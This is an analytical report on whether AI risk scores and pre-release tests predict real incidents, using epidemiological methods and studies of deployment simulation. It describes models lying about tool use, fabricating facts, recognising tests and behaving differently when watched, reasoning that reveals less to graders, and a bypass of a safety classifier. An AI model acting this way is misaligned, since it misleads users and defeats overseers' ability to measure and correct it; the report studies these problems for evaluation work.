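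VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, defend the E-value by pointing out that 52 of 69 comparable papers without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. They want researchers to name the confounders they suspect and to compare the E-value with the strength of the confounders they measured. They concede that with several unmeasured confounders, even a large E-value is weak evidence of causation, and that with three or four important ones, the data are probably unsuitable for answering the question. The E-value works best when researchers have one known confounder in mind or have already adjusted for all the known ones.

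An E-value addresses confounding but no other bias. A risk ratio of 3 has an E-value of 5.4 even if it comes entirely from a threefold difference in how often incidents are recorded.

### Chat sessions and agent sessions

A hypothetical case shows how an AI risk score could pass for a cause. Suppose that incidents happen once per million chat sessions and ten times per million agent sessions, whatever the model's score. People use the high-score models mostly as agents and the low-score models mostly for chat:

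| | High-score models | Low-score models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat sessions | 20 million | 80 million |
| Agent sessions | 80 million | 20 million |
| Incidents in chat | 20 | 80 |
| Incidents in agent work | 800 | 200 |
| All incidents | 820 | 280 |
| Incidents per million sessions | 8.2 | 2.8 |

The crude rate ratio is 8.2/2.8, or 2.9, but the ratio is 1 within both chat and agent work. Switching to a model with a lower score would not prevent any incidents, as with the careful and careless customers of agents A and B.

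Neither of the usual checks would detect this. With 1,100 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.6 to 3.4, so chance is an implausible explanation. The E-value is 2.93 + √(2.93 × 1.93), or about 5.3, well above the values that researchers found reassuring in those 87 papers.

The confounder is the kind of use. Agent sessions make up 80% of sessions among the high-score models and 20% among the others, a ratio of 4, and they carry ten times the risk of other sessions. Ratios of 4 and 10 could together produce a risk ratio of at most 4 × 10 / (4 + 10 − 1), or 3.1, which is enough to explain the observed 2.9. An analyst who required each ratio to reach 5.3 would have wrongly dismissed this confounder, because one of its ratios is only 4.

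The same confounder can hide a real effect. Suppose high-score models have three times the risk of low-score models in both kinds of use, but people use them mostly for chat, perhaps because companies keep them away from riskier work. The high-score models would then have 3 incidents per million chat sessions and 30 per million agent sessions, for a total of 840 incidents in 80 million chat and 20 million agent sessions. The low-score models, at their original rates, would have 820 incidents in 20 million chat and 80 million agent sessions. The crude ratio is 1.02, so a weak association does not prove that a score is useless.

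These rates are invented, but ratios of 4 and 10 are plausible for AI. Almost anyone can get lung cancer, but a chatbot without tools cannot delete a customer's database, so for that kind of harm the ratio between agent work and plain chat has no upper limit. Even within agent work, small changes in how people use a model can matter as much as the choice of model. Kouremetis's anti-cheating instructions cut the cheating rate to about a quarter of what it was. An exposure ratio of 4 requires only that one developer sells mainly to programmers who run agents and another sells mainly to people who want to chat.

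Several confounders could also act together. If two of them each produced a ratio of 2.9, occurred independently of each other and multiplied the incident rate, together they would produce a ratio of about 8.6, not far below the 10.7 for smoking and lung cancer in the American study.

### Common causes of scores and incidents

A causal diagram for a risk score starts with a model's underlying tendency, such as a tendency to cheat. One arrow runs from the tendency to the score. Another runs from the tendency to incidents, and this is the arrow that investigators want to test. Each confounder adds a pair of arrows, one towards the tendency or the score and one towards the recorded incidents. Six candidates are likely:

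| Confounder | Arrow towards the score | Arrow towards recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of deployment | Developers train models differently for agent work, which may teach them to exploit loopholes | Agents can delete files and spend money |
| Amount of use | A popular model brings in revenue and complaints, which may lead to more safety training | More sessions mean more incidents, and attackers prefer popular targets |
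| Capability | A capable model may recognise more traps in a test, or find more loopholes | Customers trust it with harder and riskier work, though it makes fewer mistakes |
| Developer | Companies differ in safety training and in how closely they train towards the tests | Companies differ in customers, monitoring and willingness to disclose |
| Press attention | Bad publicity may prompt a developer to train away a particular fault | Journalists find more of the company's incidents |
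| Calendar time | Training methods and tests change from year to year | Agent use and reporting habits change as well |

Dividing incidents by the amount of use removes confounding by use only if incidents grow in proportion to use. If attackers concentrate on the most popular system, its incidents per session will rise with its popularity, and some confounding will remain. Capability poses a different problem because its effects can be positive or negative. The benchmark audits found that more capable models did better on some safety tests and worse on others, so capability could create an association between the metric and incidents or hide one.

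The confounders also affect each other. A developer's choices influence how capable its models are, who uses them and how much press coverage they get, and nearly everything changes with time. This overlap is partly helpful, because adjusting for one variable can block several paths at once. For example, comparing models from the same developer removes every difference between companies that stays constant, including unmeasured ones.

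Adjusting for more variables can also make an estimate worse. *A First Course in Causal Inference* warns against adjusting for anything that the exposure or the outcome has affected. The kind of deployment can be such a variable. If a developer planned a model for agent work before training it, deployment is a confounder. But if customers gave the model access to their files because they had read a low score, deployment is a consequence of the score, and adjusting for it would remove part of the score's effect. The textbook also cautions against adjusting for variables that affect only the exposure, since this amplifies any bias from unmeasured confounders. The version of a test that a model happened to take may be one of these variables.

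### Adjusting with few developers

Investigators adjust for a confounder by comparing systems that have the same value of it. This is easy in the chat and agent example, because both groups of models have millions of sessions of each kind. An insurer would only need to log the kind of session with each incident and session count. If people used high-score models only as agents and low-score models only for chat, no such comparison would be possible. Statistical software would usually still produce an adjusted ratio, but only by extrapolating to combinations of score and use that never occurred.

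Adjusting for the developer quickly runs into this problem because a few companies make most of the leading models, and each company's models tend to resemble one another. Suppose one developer's three models score 5%, 6% and 7% on a cheating test, and another's score 45%, 50% and 55%. About 98% of the variation in scores is between the two companies. Comparing models only within a company discards that 98%, and what remains may be mostly noise. Faisal's interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is more than three times as wide as the first developer's 2-point range.

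Comparing models within a company brings back other confounders. A developer's third model is usually newer and more capable than its first, and more often used as an agent. If it also has a lower score and fewer incidents, three models are too few to tell which of these changes was responsible. Adjusting for measured company characteristics instead of for the developer doesn't help much either. With five companies and six characteristics, infinitely many combinations of effects would fit the incident rates perfectly.

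Researchers studying AI models cannot enlarge a small sample of leading developers the way medical researchers can often recruit more patients. Recording more incidents at the same five companies would only make the estimates of their incident rates more precise.

### Scores by model, incidents by company

Testers score individual models, but a news report or lawsuit about an incident often names only the company. An analyst might then compare each company's average score with its overall incident rate. Concluding from this comparison that models with riskier scores have more incidents would be an ecological fallacy, an inference about individuals from data about groups.

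In this invented example, each of two companies has two models, and every model carries out the same number of tasks. The last two columns give two possible states of the world:

| | Score | Incidents per million tasks, if scores track risk within companies | Incidents per million tasks, if they do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, first model | 10% | 2 | 4 |
| Company A, second model | 30% | 4 | 2 |
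| **Company A overall** | **20%** | **3** | **3** |
| Company B, first model | 30% | 6 | 8 |
| Company B, second model | 50% | 8 | 6 |
| **Company B overall** | **40%** | **7** | **7** |

The company records are identical in both cases, with 3 incidents per million tasks at A and 7 at B, and the company with the higher average score has the higher incident rate. Yet a customer of company A who chose the lower-scoring model would halve the risk in one case and double it in the other.

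If an analyst copied each company's incident rate onto all its models, the spreadsheet would have four rows, and a statistical program would treat them as four independent results when there are only two. An unweighted average of scores is also misleading if customers do nearly all their work with one of the models. Only records of which model was used and how much can separate the two cases in the table.

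### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI medical devices offer a real association of this kind, and they have better records than most AI systems. Nearly all reach the American market through the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 510(k) route, which does not require prospective tests on people. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined whether devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Missing validation is a warning sign visible before release, though not a risk score, and the recall data come from a separate database.

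Of 950 devices, 60 (6.3%) had at least one recall by November 2024. Of the 182 recalls in total, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 came within a year of clearance. After adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without validation as for devices with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

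According to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, an odds ratio can replace a risk ratio in the E-value formula when the outcome affects fewer than about 15% of cases. The E-value here is therefore about 5.0, and about 2.6 for the lower end of the interval. Both figures look less convincing given the effect of company type in the same study.

Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recalls, roughly ten times as many recalls per device as private companies. After adjustment, public ownership was associated with 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6), about twice the odds ratio for missing validation. Company type was also associated with validation, at least among the recalled devices. Validation was missing for 40% of recalled devices from private companies, 77.7% from established public companies and 96.9% from smaller public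 companies.

Because the analysis included company type, this difference should not account for the remaining ratio of 2.8. But company type may itself reflect several other differences. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press public companies to launch products faster. Public companies may also sell more units, so more hospitals could notice a fault. The study did not adjust for the number of units in use. Recalls of devices without validation were also larger, averaging 12,193 units against 6,523 for validated devices, which would fit wider sales.

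By Cornfield's reasoning, if wide sales made a recall ten times as likely, widely sold devices would have to be at least 3.5 times as common among devices without validation as among validated ones to explain a ratio of 2.8. Being 1.7 times as common would be enough to bring the lower end of the interval down to 1. An ordinary confounder such as sales volume might therefore be enough reason to doubt the association.

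A later study found a weaker link after adjusting for more variables. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one, a crude ratio of 3.0. In their full model, a typical device's estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, a ratio of 1.3. For devices with no information on whether a study existed, the hazard ratio (which compares the rates of recall over time) was 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52.

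Hardware may explain some of the crude association. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% for software alone, and the hazard ratio was still 4.45 in the full model. Hardware would inflate the crude association if combined devices were also less likely to have a clinical study.

However, confounding is not the only possible cause of the drop from 3.0 to 1.3. Ren and colleagues used a statistical method that pulls weak associations towards 1 to avoid false findings when there are few recalls and many variables. They also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If poor validation leads to faults that are first reported and then cause a recall, this adjustment removes part of the effect of poor validation on recalls.

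A recall is also a company's response to a fault, so a conscientious manufacturer may issue more recalls than a careless one with equally faulty devices.

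## Gradient and consistency in tests against deployed behaviour

A single association between scores and incidents is weak evidence, because many confounders could explain it. Investigators can also look for a pattern across many comparisons, which is the idea behind Hill's viewpoints of gradient and consistency.

For a risk metric, a gradient would mean that harm rises with the score across its whole range. If agents that cheat in 10%, 20% and 40% of test runs caused 2, 4 and 8 incidents per million tasks, a buyer would know how many more incidents to expect from an agent with a higher score. A confounder can produce the same pattern, as overcrowded housing did in the tuberculosis example, so a gradient supports a forecast better than it supports a causal claim. Consistency would mean the association reappears with other developers' models, other tests of the same property, and in later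 periods.

Nobody appears to have checked a metric for gradient or consistency against recorded harm. The closest published work instead uses the misbehaviour rate as its outcome, which is the share of a deployed system's responses that a fixed grading procedure marks as undesired.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT and then compared the forecasts with what happened. Their method, deployment simulation, replays real past conversations with a model that is not yet in use. It has five steps:

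1. Draw a random sample of recent user messages to the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

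The data were about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with its predecessors GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes ChatGPT's business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate and harassment. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

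Replaying conversations removes one of the confounders in incident records. If the old and new models answer the same messages, a difference between them can't come from one having more agent users. But the simulation covers only a single reply, so users can't react to it, and people may bring different work to a more capable model.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Across 20 categories for each of the three later models (60 pairs in total), forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same at any level. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15.

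Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a conventional safety test. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are real user messages that got earlier models to misbehave, and the company reports each new model's failure rate on them. These scores exist for nine of the 20 content categories. In those nine, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84% of such changes.

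The gap of five cases comes from only two categories, with three cases in extremism and two in help with violent crime. In extremism, every model scored 0.0% on the challenging prompts, so the test predicted no change and Williams and colleagues counted it as wrong. It is fair to penalise a test that can't separate the models, but predicting no change is a different fault from predicting a change in the wrong direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

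For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their predictions in advance. They filed a first set of forecasts before the release in March 2026, improved the simulation, and filed a second set in April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the simplest possible forecast, which is that every rate stays where it was under the previous model. They scored each forecast by

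−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies graded, and K is the number flagged. A lower score is better, and the penalty is heavy when a forecast treats a common misbehaviour as rare.

The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the no-change forecast (p = 0.66), so the hypothesis got no support. Three categories account for most of the result:

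| Flagged replies per 100,000 | Previous model's rate | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, and the no-change forecast did not. The simulation's error on fabricated facts roughly cancelled that advantage, so calculator hacking determined which forecast was more accurate overall. In an earlier version of the analysis, the other forecast did better, though not significantly, because someone had wrongly entered the previous rate for fabricated facts as 74.

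Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison selects categories by their outcome. A no-change forecast is bound to do badly in categories that changed a lot, and nobody knows before a release which ones those will be.

A second hypothesis, that the simulation would be more accurate than rates estimated from the challenging prompts, fared better. The simulation had lower error in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmed, because they had to correct the prompt-based estimates after seeing the outcomes. Those estimates were also a weak baseline, since each came from a line fitted to only three earlier models. For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 scored 0.0% on the prompts, which translated into an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual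 rate was 11.4.

The largest single error was in the forecast for calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, and it implied a steep fall from the previous model's rate when the rate actually tripled. A developer who relied on it would have thought the problem was nearly fixed.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the messages were the same, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the artificial environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including this one. If the environment had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for the method because it is easier for developers to make an environment more realistic than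 to predict what users will type.

### What the correlation of 0.91 contains

A correlation of 0.91 may show little more than that some misbehaviours are common and others rare. GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 for mentioning that it might be under test to 322.3 per 100,000 for fabricated facts. Any forecast that gets this spread roughly right will have a high correlation, even if it can't tell safer models from more dangerous ones.

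An invented example shows how far this can go. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies:

| | Model A, forecast | Model A, actual | Model B, forecast | Model B, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare misbehaviour | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Occasional misbehaviour | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Common misbehaviour | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

The forecasts name the wrong model as safer in every row. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation with the actual rates is 0.93.

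The published rates for GPT-5.4 suggest that something similar happens in the real data. Across the 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the actual rates at about 0.88, while the previous model's rates, which contain no information about GPT-5.4, correlate with them at about 0.87.

Williams and colleagues list forecasts and outcomes for all three releases in the nine categories that also have challenging prompts. Across these 27 pairs, the correlation between forecast and outcome is about 0.89, close to the figure for all 60. However, about 92% of the variation in actual rates is between categories. Subtracting each category's average leaves only the differences between releases, and the correlation drops to about −0.05. In these categories, the forecasts did not help predict which release would misbehave more.

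That estimate is rough because it rests on only three releases, and some of the rates are based on very few cases. GPT-5.2's rate for extremism, 0.8 per 100,000, corresponds to about two replies in the whole sample. The other 11 categories might also look better, since they include the largest changes. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour in these releases, and the automated audit would have found it before release.

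Each forecast for a new release used a different set of conversations from the last, with its own errors in the environment. The forecasts do much better when the old and new models replay the same conversations, because errors that affect both equally cancel out. For the same nine categories, the simulated change from one release to the next has a correlation of about 0.60 with the actual change. This is far lower than 0.91, but it is the relevant figure for a buyer or developer choosing between two models. OpenAI now reports its forecasts this way, and the predicted changes in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report issued with the model, come from comparing one simulation with another.

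### The right direction without a gradient

The challenging prompts are closer than the simulation to what most people mean by a safety score, and the results for hateful content show how such a score can do well on direction and still have no gradient:

| Model | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Hateful replies per 100,000 in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
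| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 |

The score and the rate in deployment moved in the same direction from each model to the next, but their rank correlation across the four models is exactly 0. GPT-5 had the lowest rate in deployment and the second-highest score, while GPT-5.4 had the highest rate and the second-lowest score. A regulator who capped the score at 10% would have blocked GPT-5 and passed GPT-5.4.

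Four models are too few to show that the score is worthless, and the people and instructions around the models also changed. The score has also moved for reasons unrelated to hate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% of the hate prompts, more than double GPT-5.4's rate. OpenAI found that the increase came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

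### The same method with public conversations

Consistency requires the result to hold when the material changes. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the misbehaviour rates with those in ChatGPT.

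Across all models and categories, the correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Sheahan and Carroll also compared models within each category, which the 0.91 figure does not do. They ranked the models by their rate on WildChat and again by their rate in use. The average rank correlation over 18 categories was 0.57, much higher than chance would produce. For example, if five models whose true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 were ranked 2, 1, 5, 3, 4, the correlation would be 0.6, and three of the ten possible pairs would be in the wrong order. In the parallel analysis by Williams and colleagues, WildChat results identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

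Old public chats therefore give outside auditors, who have no access to ChatGPT's logs, some information about which model misbehaves more. Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deceptive behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

The method was less accurate for agent work. For six categories that Sheahan and Carroll linked to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 3.6, which covers the same six categories and two others. It probably reflects a different way of averaging, in which a few very large errors dominate. Larger errors for agent work are still plausible, because WildChat consists mainly of short chats without tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations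 had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user said only hello.

A misbehaving model can also do the most damage when it works as an agent. Even the 37-fold figure comes from ChatGPT, which has far less agent work than Codex, so it doesn't show how WildChat would perform for a full-time coding agent.

### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank fifteen models from four companies. The models replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without using a list of categories. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates long conversations designed to draw out serious misconduct, such as deception or undermining human oversight. For these eleven, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in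 the same order.

Such close agreement is surprising because tests with the same label often ranked models differently in the benchmark audits, and because everyday questions from 2023 have little in common with Petri's staged crises. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Ordinary chats may reveal a broad tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals, which any large set of conversations would expose. If the second explanation is right, both rankings measure general quality and provide little evidence about serious misconduct.

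The WildChat material is dull, which favours the second explanation. A conversation consisting of "hello" gives a model no opportunity to undermine oversight, so the differences between models there probably had a more mundane cause. One could test the two explanations by scoring Petri's most serious scenarios separately and checking whether the agreement holds.

Other features of the comparison may have raised the correlation. The two sets of scores show a similar trend over time, so release date alone could produce some of the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll also inferred from release dates which models the unlabelled points on the published Petri chart represented. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have been biased towards other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order of the 15 models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

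Whatever the explanation, the result shows only that two tests agree. Sheahan and Carroll had no data on how the other companies' models behaved in use, so they can't show that either ranking predicts anything outside OpenAI.

### Tests that models recognise

A conventional test may also fail to predict behaviour in deployment because the model can detect that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, its score describes only its behaviour under testing, and adding test items will not correct that.

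To measure how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it misclassified seem to have come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

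A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so a separate monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. Such statements appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment-test runs and in 0.018% of real conversations. The monitors also classified these thoughts as affecting the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulation.

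Simulation may be losing this advantage for agents. An agent's work depends on files, services and earlier actions, so the simulation has to invent what the agent's tools would have returned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to agents. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done.

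In the same replay, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Test awareness stated in the reasoning doesn't explain the difference, because Astra still had about 57% fewer flags on tasks where neither model mentioned a test. But a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of awareness, and argues that we should assume future versions know when they are being tested.

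### Later periods and other developers

Misbehaviour rates change even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates within each release before GPT-5.4. For the median category, the rate varied more within a release than between releases. Only the most variable categories changed more between releases. The cause of a given change is hard to identify because the mix of users shifts and OpenAI edits the system prompt.

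The timing of the outcome measurement can therefore matter as much as the choice of model when validating a score. Suppose a model's rate drifts between 10 and 20 per 100,000 over two months while its successor's drifts between 12 and 24. A study that sampled the older model at its peak and the newer one at its low point would rank them the wrong way round. A score fixed before release can't reflect this drift, and averaging it out takes more than one measurement after release.

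OpenAI's later releases have provided few further tests of the forecasts. The company published forecasts with GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and warned that they were experimental and sometimes considerably biased. It then changed its simulation so much before releasing GPT-5.6 in July that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what had happened. OpenAI checked the new version of the simulation by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations, and the median error was a factor of 1.2. This result shows that the simulated environment had become more realistic, but not that the forecasts for the next model were right, because the check involved no new model.

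No other developer appears to have published a comparable check of forecasts against rates in deployment. All the outcomes in this evidence come from one company's models, one product and one family of graders. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour, which would be the quickest way to learn whether the result is consistent across developers.

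### One grader for forecast and outcome

The same grading procedure produces both the forecast and the measured outcome, so its errors affect both. Suppose a new model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 replies and the grader misses half the cases. The simulation will forecast 10 and the check after release will find 10, so the forecast will look perfect even though both figures are half the true rate.

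A shared error can also favour one model. Several categories depend on reading the model's reasoning. A fabricated fact, for example, counts only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was false. If a new model fabricates as often as the old one but its reasoning reveals this less often, the forecast and the outcome will both fall, and the check will appear to confirm an improvement. This could happen, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Having people grade a random sample of replies, including some that the automated grader had passed, would reveal some of these errors, though the missing evidence would hamper them too.

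The outcome also doesn't measure harm directly. Calculator hacking deceives the user about how the model got an answer, but the answer may be correct. Deployment simulation therefore offers some support for claim 2, prediction, with behaviour as a proxy for incidents. Linking the flagged replies to complaints, injuries or losses would require records that none of these studies used.

The gravest harms may be too rare for these tests to measure. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that handles a billion messages could produce up to 5,000 cases of such behaviour without the simulation detecting it.

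## Reverse causation and the effects of acting on a score

OpenAI's researchers recorded their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at how it behaved in use, so the outcomes could not have shaped the forecasts. Temporality requires this order of events. In *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, Höfler (2005) calls temporality the only one of Hill's viewpoints that is necessary for a causal claim.

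Hill thought that doubts about whether the cause came first "may not arise often", but he was more wary of them in industry, where people select their work. If workers in one trade have an unusually high rate of tuberculosis, the work may spread the infection, people prone to it may choose that trade, or the workers may have had it before they started.

AI risk scores have a similar problem. Developers, customers and regulators act on the scores, and testers rewrite their tests after incidents. A score from March may be the result of an incident in February, and a system that failed in February may well fail again in April. Dating the score before the April incident therefore rules out only the simplest kind of reverse causation, in which that incident affects the score. People's reactions to scores and to earlier incidents can still create, hide or reverse an association.

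### Incidents that change scores

A system's underlying tendency to cause incidents affects both its past and its later incidents. Past incidents also affect its score, because testers turn known failures into test items and developers repair the faults that caused those failures. The score can therefore be associated with later incidents even if it adds no information to the incident record.

Researchers on workplace safety had this problem with "safety climate", which is how employees perceive their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. They measure it by questionnaire and expect a good climate to lead to fewer injuries. In many studies, they asked employees about the climate and then compared the answers with injuries from the preceding months or years. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, objected that such a study measures the effect of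 injuries on climate, since employees judge how safe their workplace is partly from events such as a colleague breaking an arm. In 42 of the 53 published results they examined, the injuries came before the climate measurement, although most of the researchers had treated injuries as the outcome.

| Order of measurement | Results | Combined sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries, then the group's view of the climate | 10 | 251 | −0.29 |
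| The group's view of the climate, then injuries | 11 | 448 | −0.24 |
| Injuries, then an individual's view of the climate | 32 | 16,011 | −0.16 |

Beus and colleagues concluded that injuries predict a group's safety climate better than the climate predicts injuries, but the figures are too close to support a ranking. Before a correction for noise in the questionnaires, a group's safety climate had a correlation of −0.26 with earlier injuries (95% interval −0.41 to −0.10) and −0.22 with later ones (−0.37 to −0.07). A negative correlation means that a better climate goes with fewer injuries. Beus and colleagues call the difference very small. For one part of safety climate, management's commitment to safety, the order was reversed, with a correlation of −0.22 with earlier injuries and −0.30 with later ones. An earlier meta-analysis, which did not separate groups from individuals, also found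 a stronger correlation with later injuries (−0.33) than with earlier ones (−0.22).

The safer conclusion is that the association is about equally strong in both directions. *How it safety climate formed* (He, 2019) cites the meta-analysis only as evidence that safety climate predicts safety outcomes, but the meta-analysis also found that safety outcomes predict safety climate.

A correlation in either direction does not prove an effect, because a dangerous job can cause injuries year after year and also affect how workers answer a questionnaire. Beus and colleagues found signs of this. Some questionnaires asked how risky the job was, which depends on the work as well as the employer. The more unrelated questions like this a questionnaire contained, the more strongly its results correlated with past injuries. A risk score's correlation with harm could be inflated in the same way if its test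 items describe how a system is used rather than how it behaves.

Past incidents can make an AI model's risk score worse or better. Suppose model A caused 40 incidents last year and model B caused 10, with the same amount of use. If a tester builds a benchmark from the 50 incident reports, four fifths of the items will be things that A has done, so A will probably get the worse score. If A's developer then trains the model on those items, A may score better than B on a retest. The original scores would then agree with last year's incident counts and the new ones would rank the models in the opposite order, but neither comparison shows how the models will do next year.

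Something like this happened with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026. At launch, Anthropic reported that the model had complied with no harmful hacking requests in an outside partner's test, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known techniques for bypassing safeguards. Three days later, the US government restricted access to the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found another bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a better classifier (a separate AI system that blocks risky requests), which stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because weaker models could do everything it unlocked. But the launch test covered only publicly known techniques, and the 99% figure covers only a technique Anthropic had just trained against, so neither result estimates how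 well the safeguards would resist a technique that nobody has reported yet.

A score that only records past incidents can still predict later ones, because incident-prone systems often stay that way. But it adds nothing for an insurer that already has the incident record. A fair test of prediction is therefore whether adding the score improves on a forecast from past incident rates alone. A score would be most useful for a new model with no record, but one based on the failures of older models may be least reliable there.

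### Scores that trigger safeguards

A score can also affect incidents, because people act on it. In the diagram, the underlying tendency directly raises the number of incidents. It also raises the score, which leads people to add safeguards that lower the number of incidents. If the safeguards are effective enough, a stronger tendency leads to fewer incidents overall.

In this hypothetical case, a developer adds safeguards only to the model that a risk test has flagged:

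| | Flagged model | Unflagged model |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million sessions without extra safeguards | 10 | 2 |
| Share of incidents that the extra safeguards prevent | 90% | none added |
| Incidents per million sessions in the records | 1 | 2 |

The flagged model is five times as dangerous, yet the records show half as many incidents. In general,

observed rate ratio = underlying rate ratio × (1 − share prevented)

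which here is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the safeguards prevented 80% of incidents, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the score would look useless. Above 80%, the score appears to point the wrong way. Someone who trusted the records might scrap the test, or remove the safeguards as unnecessary and raise the flagged model's incident rate tenfold.

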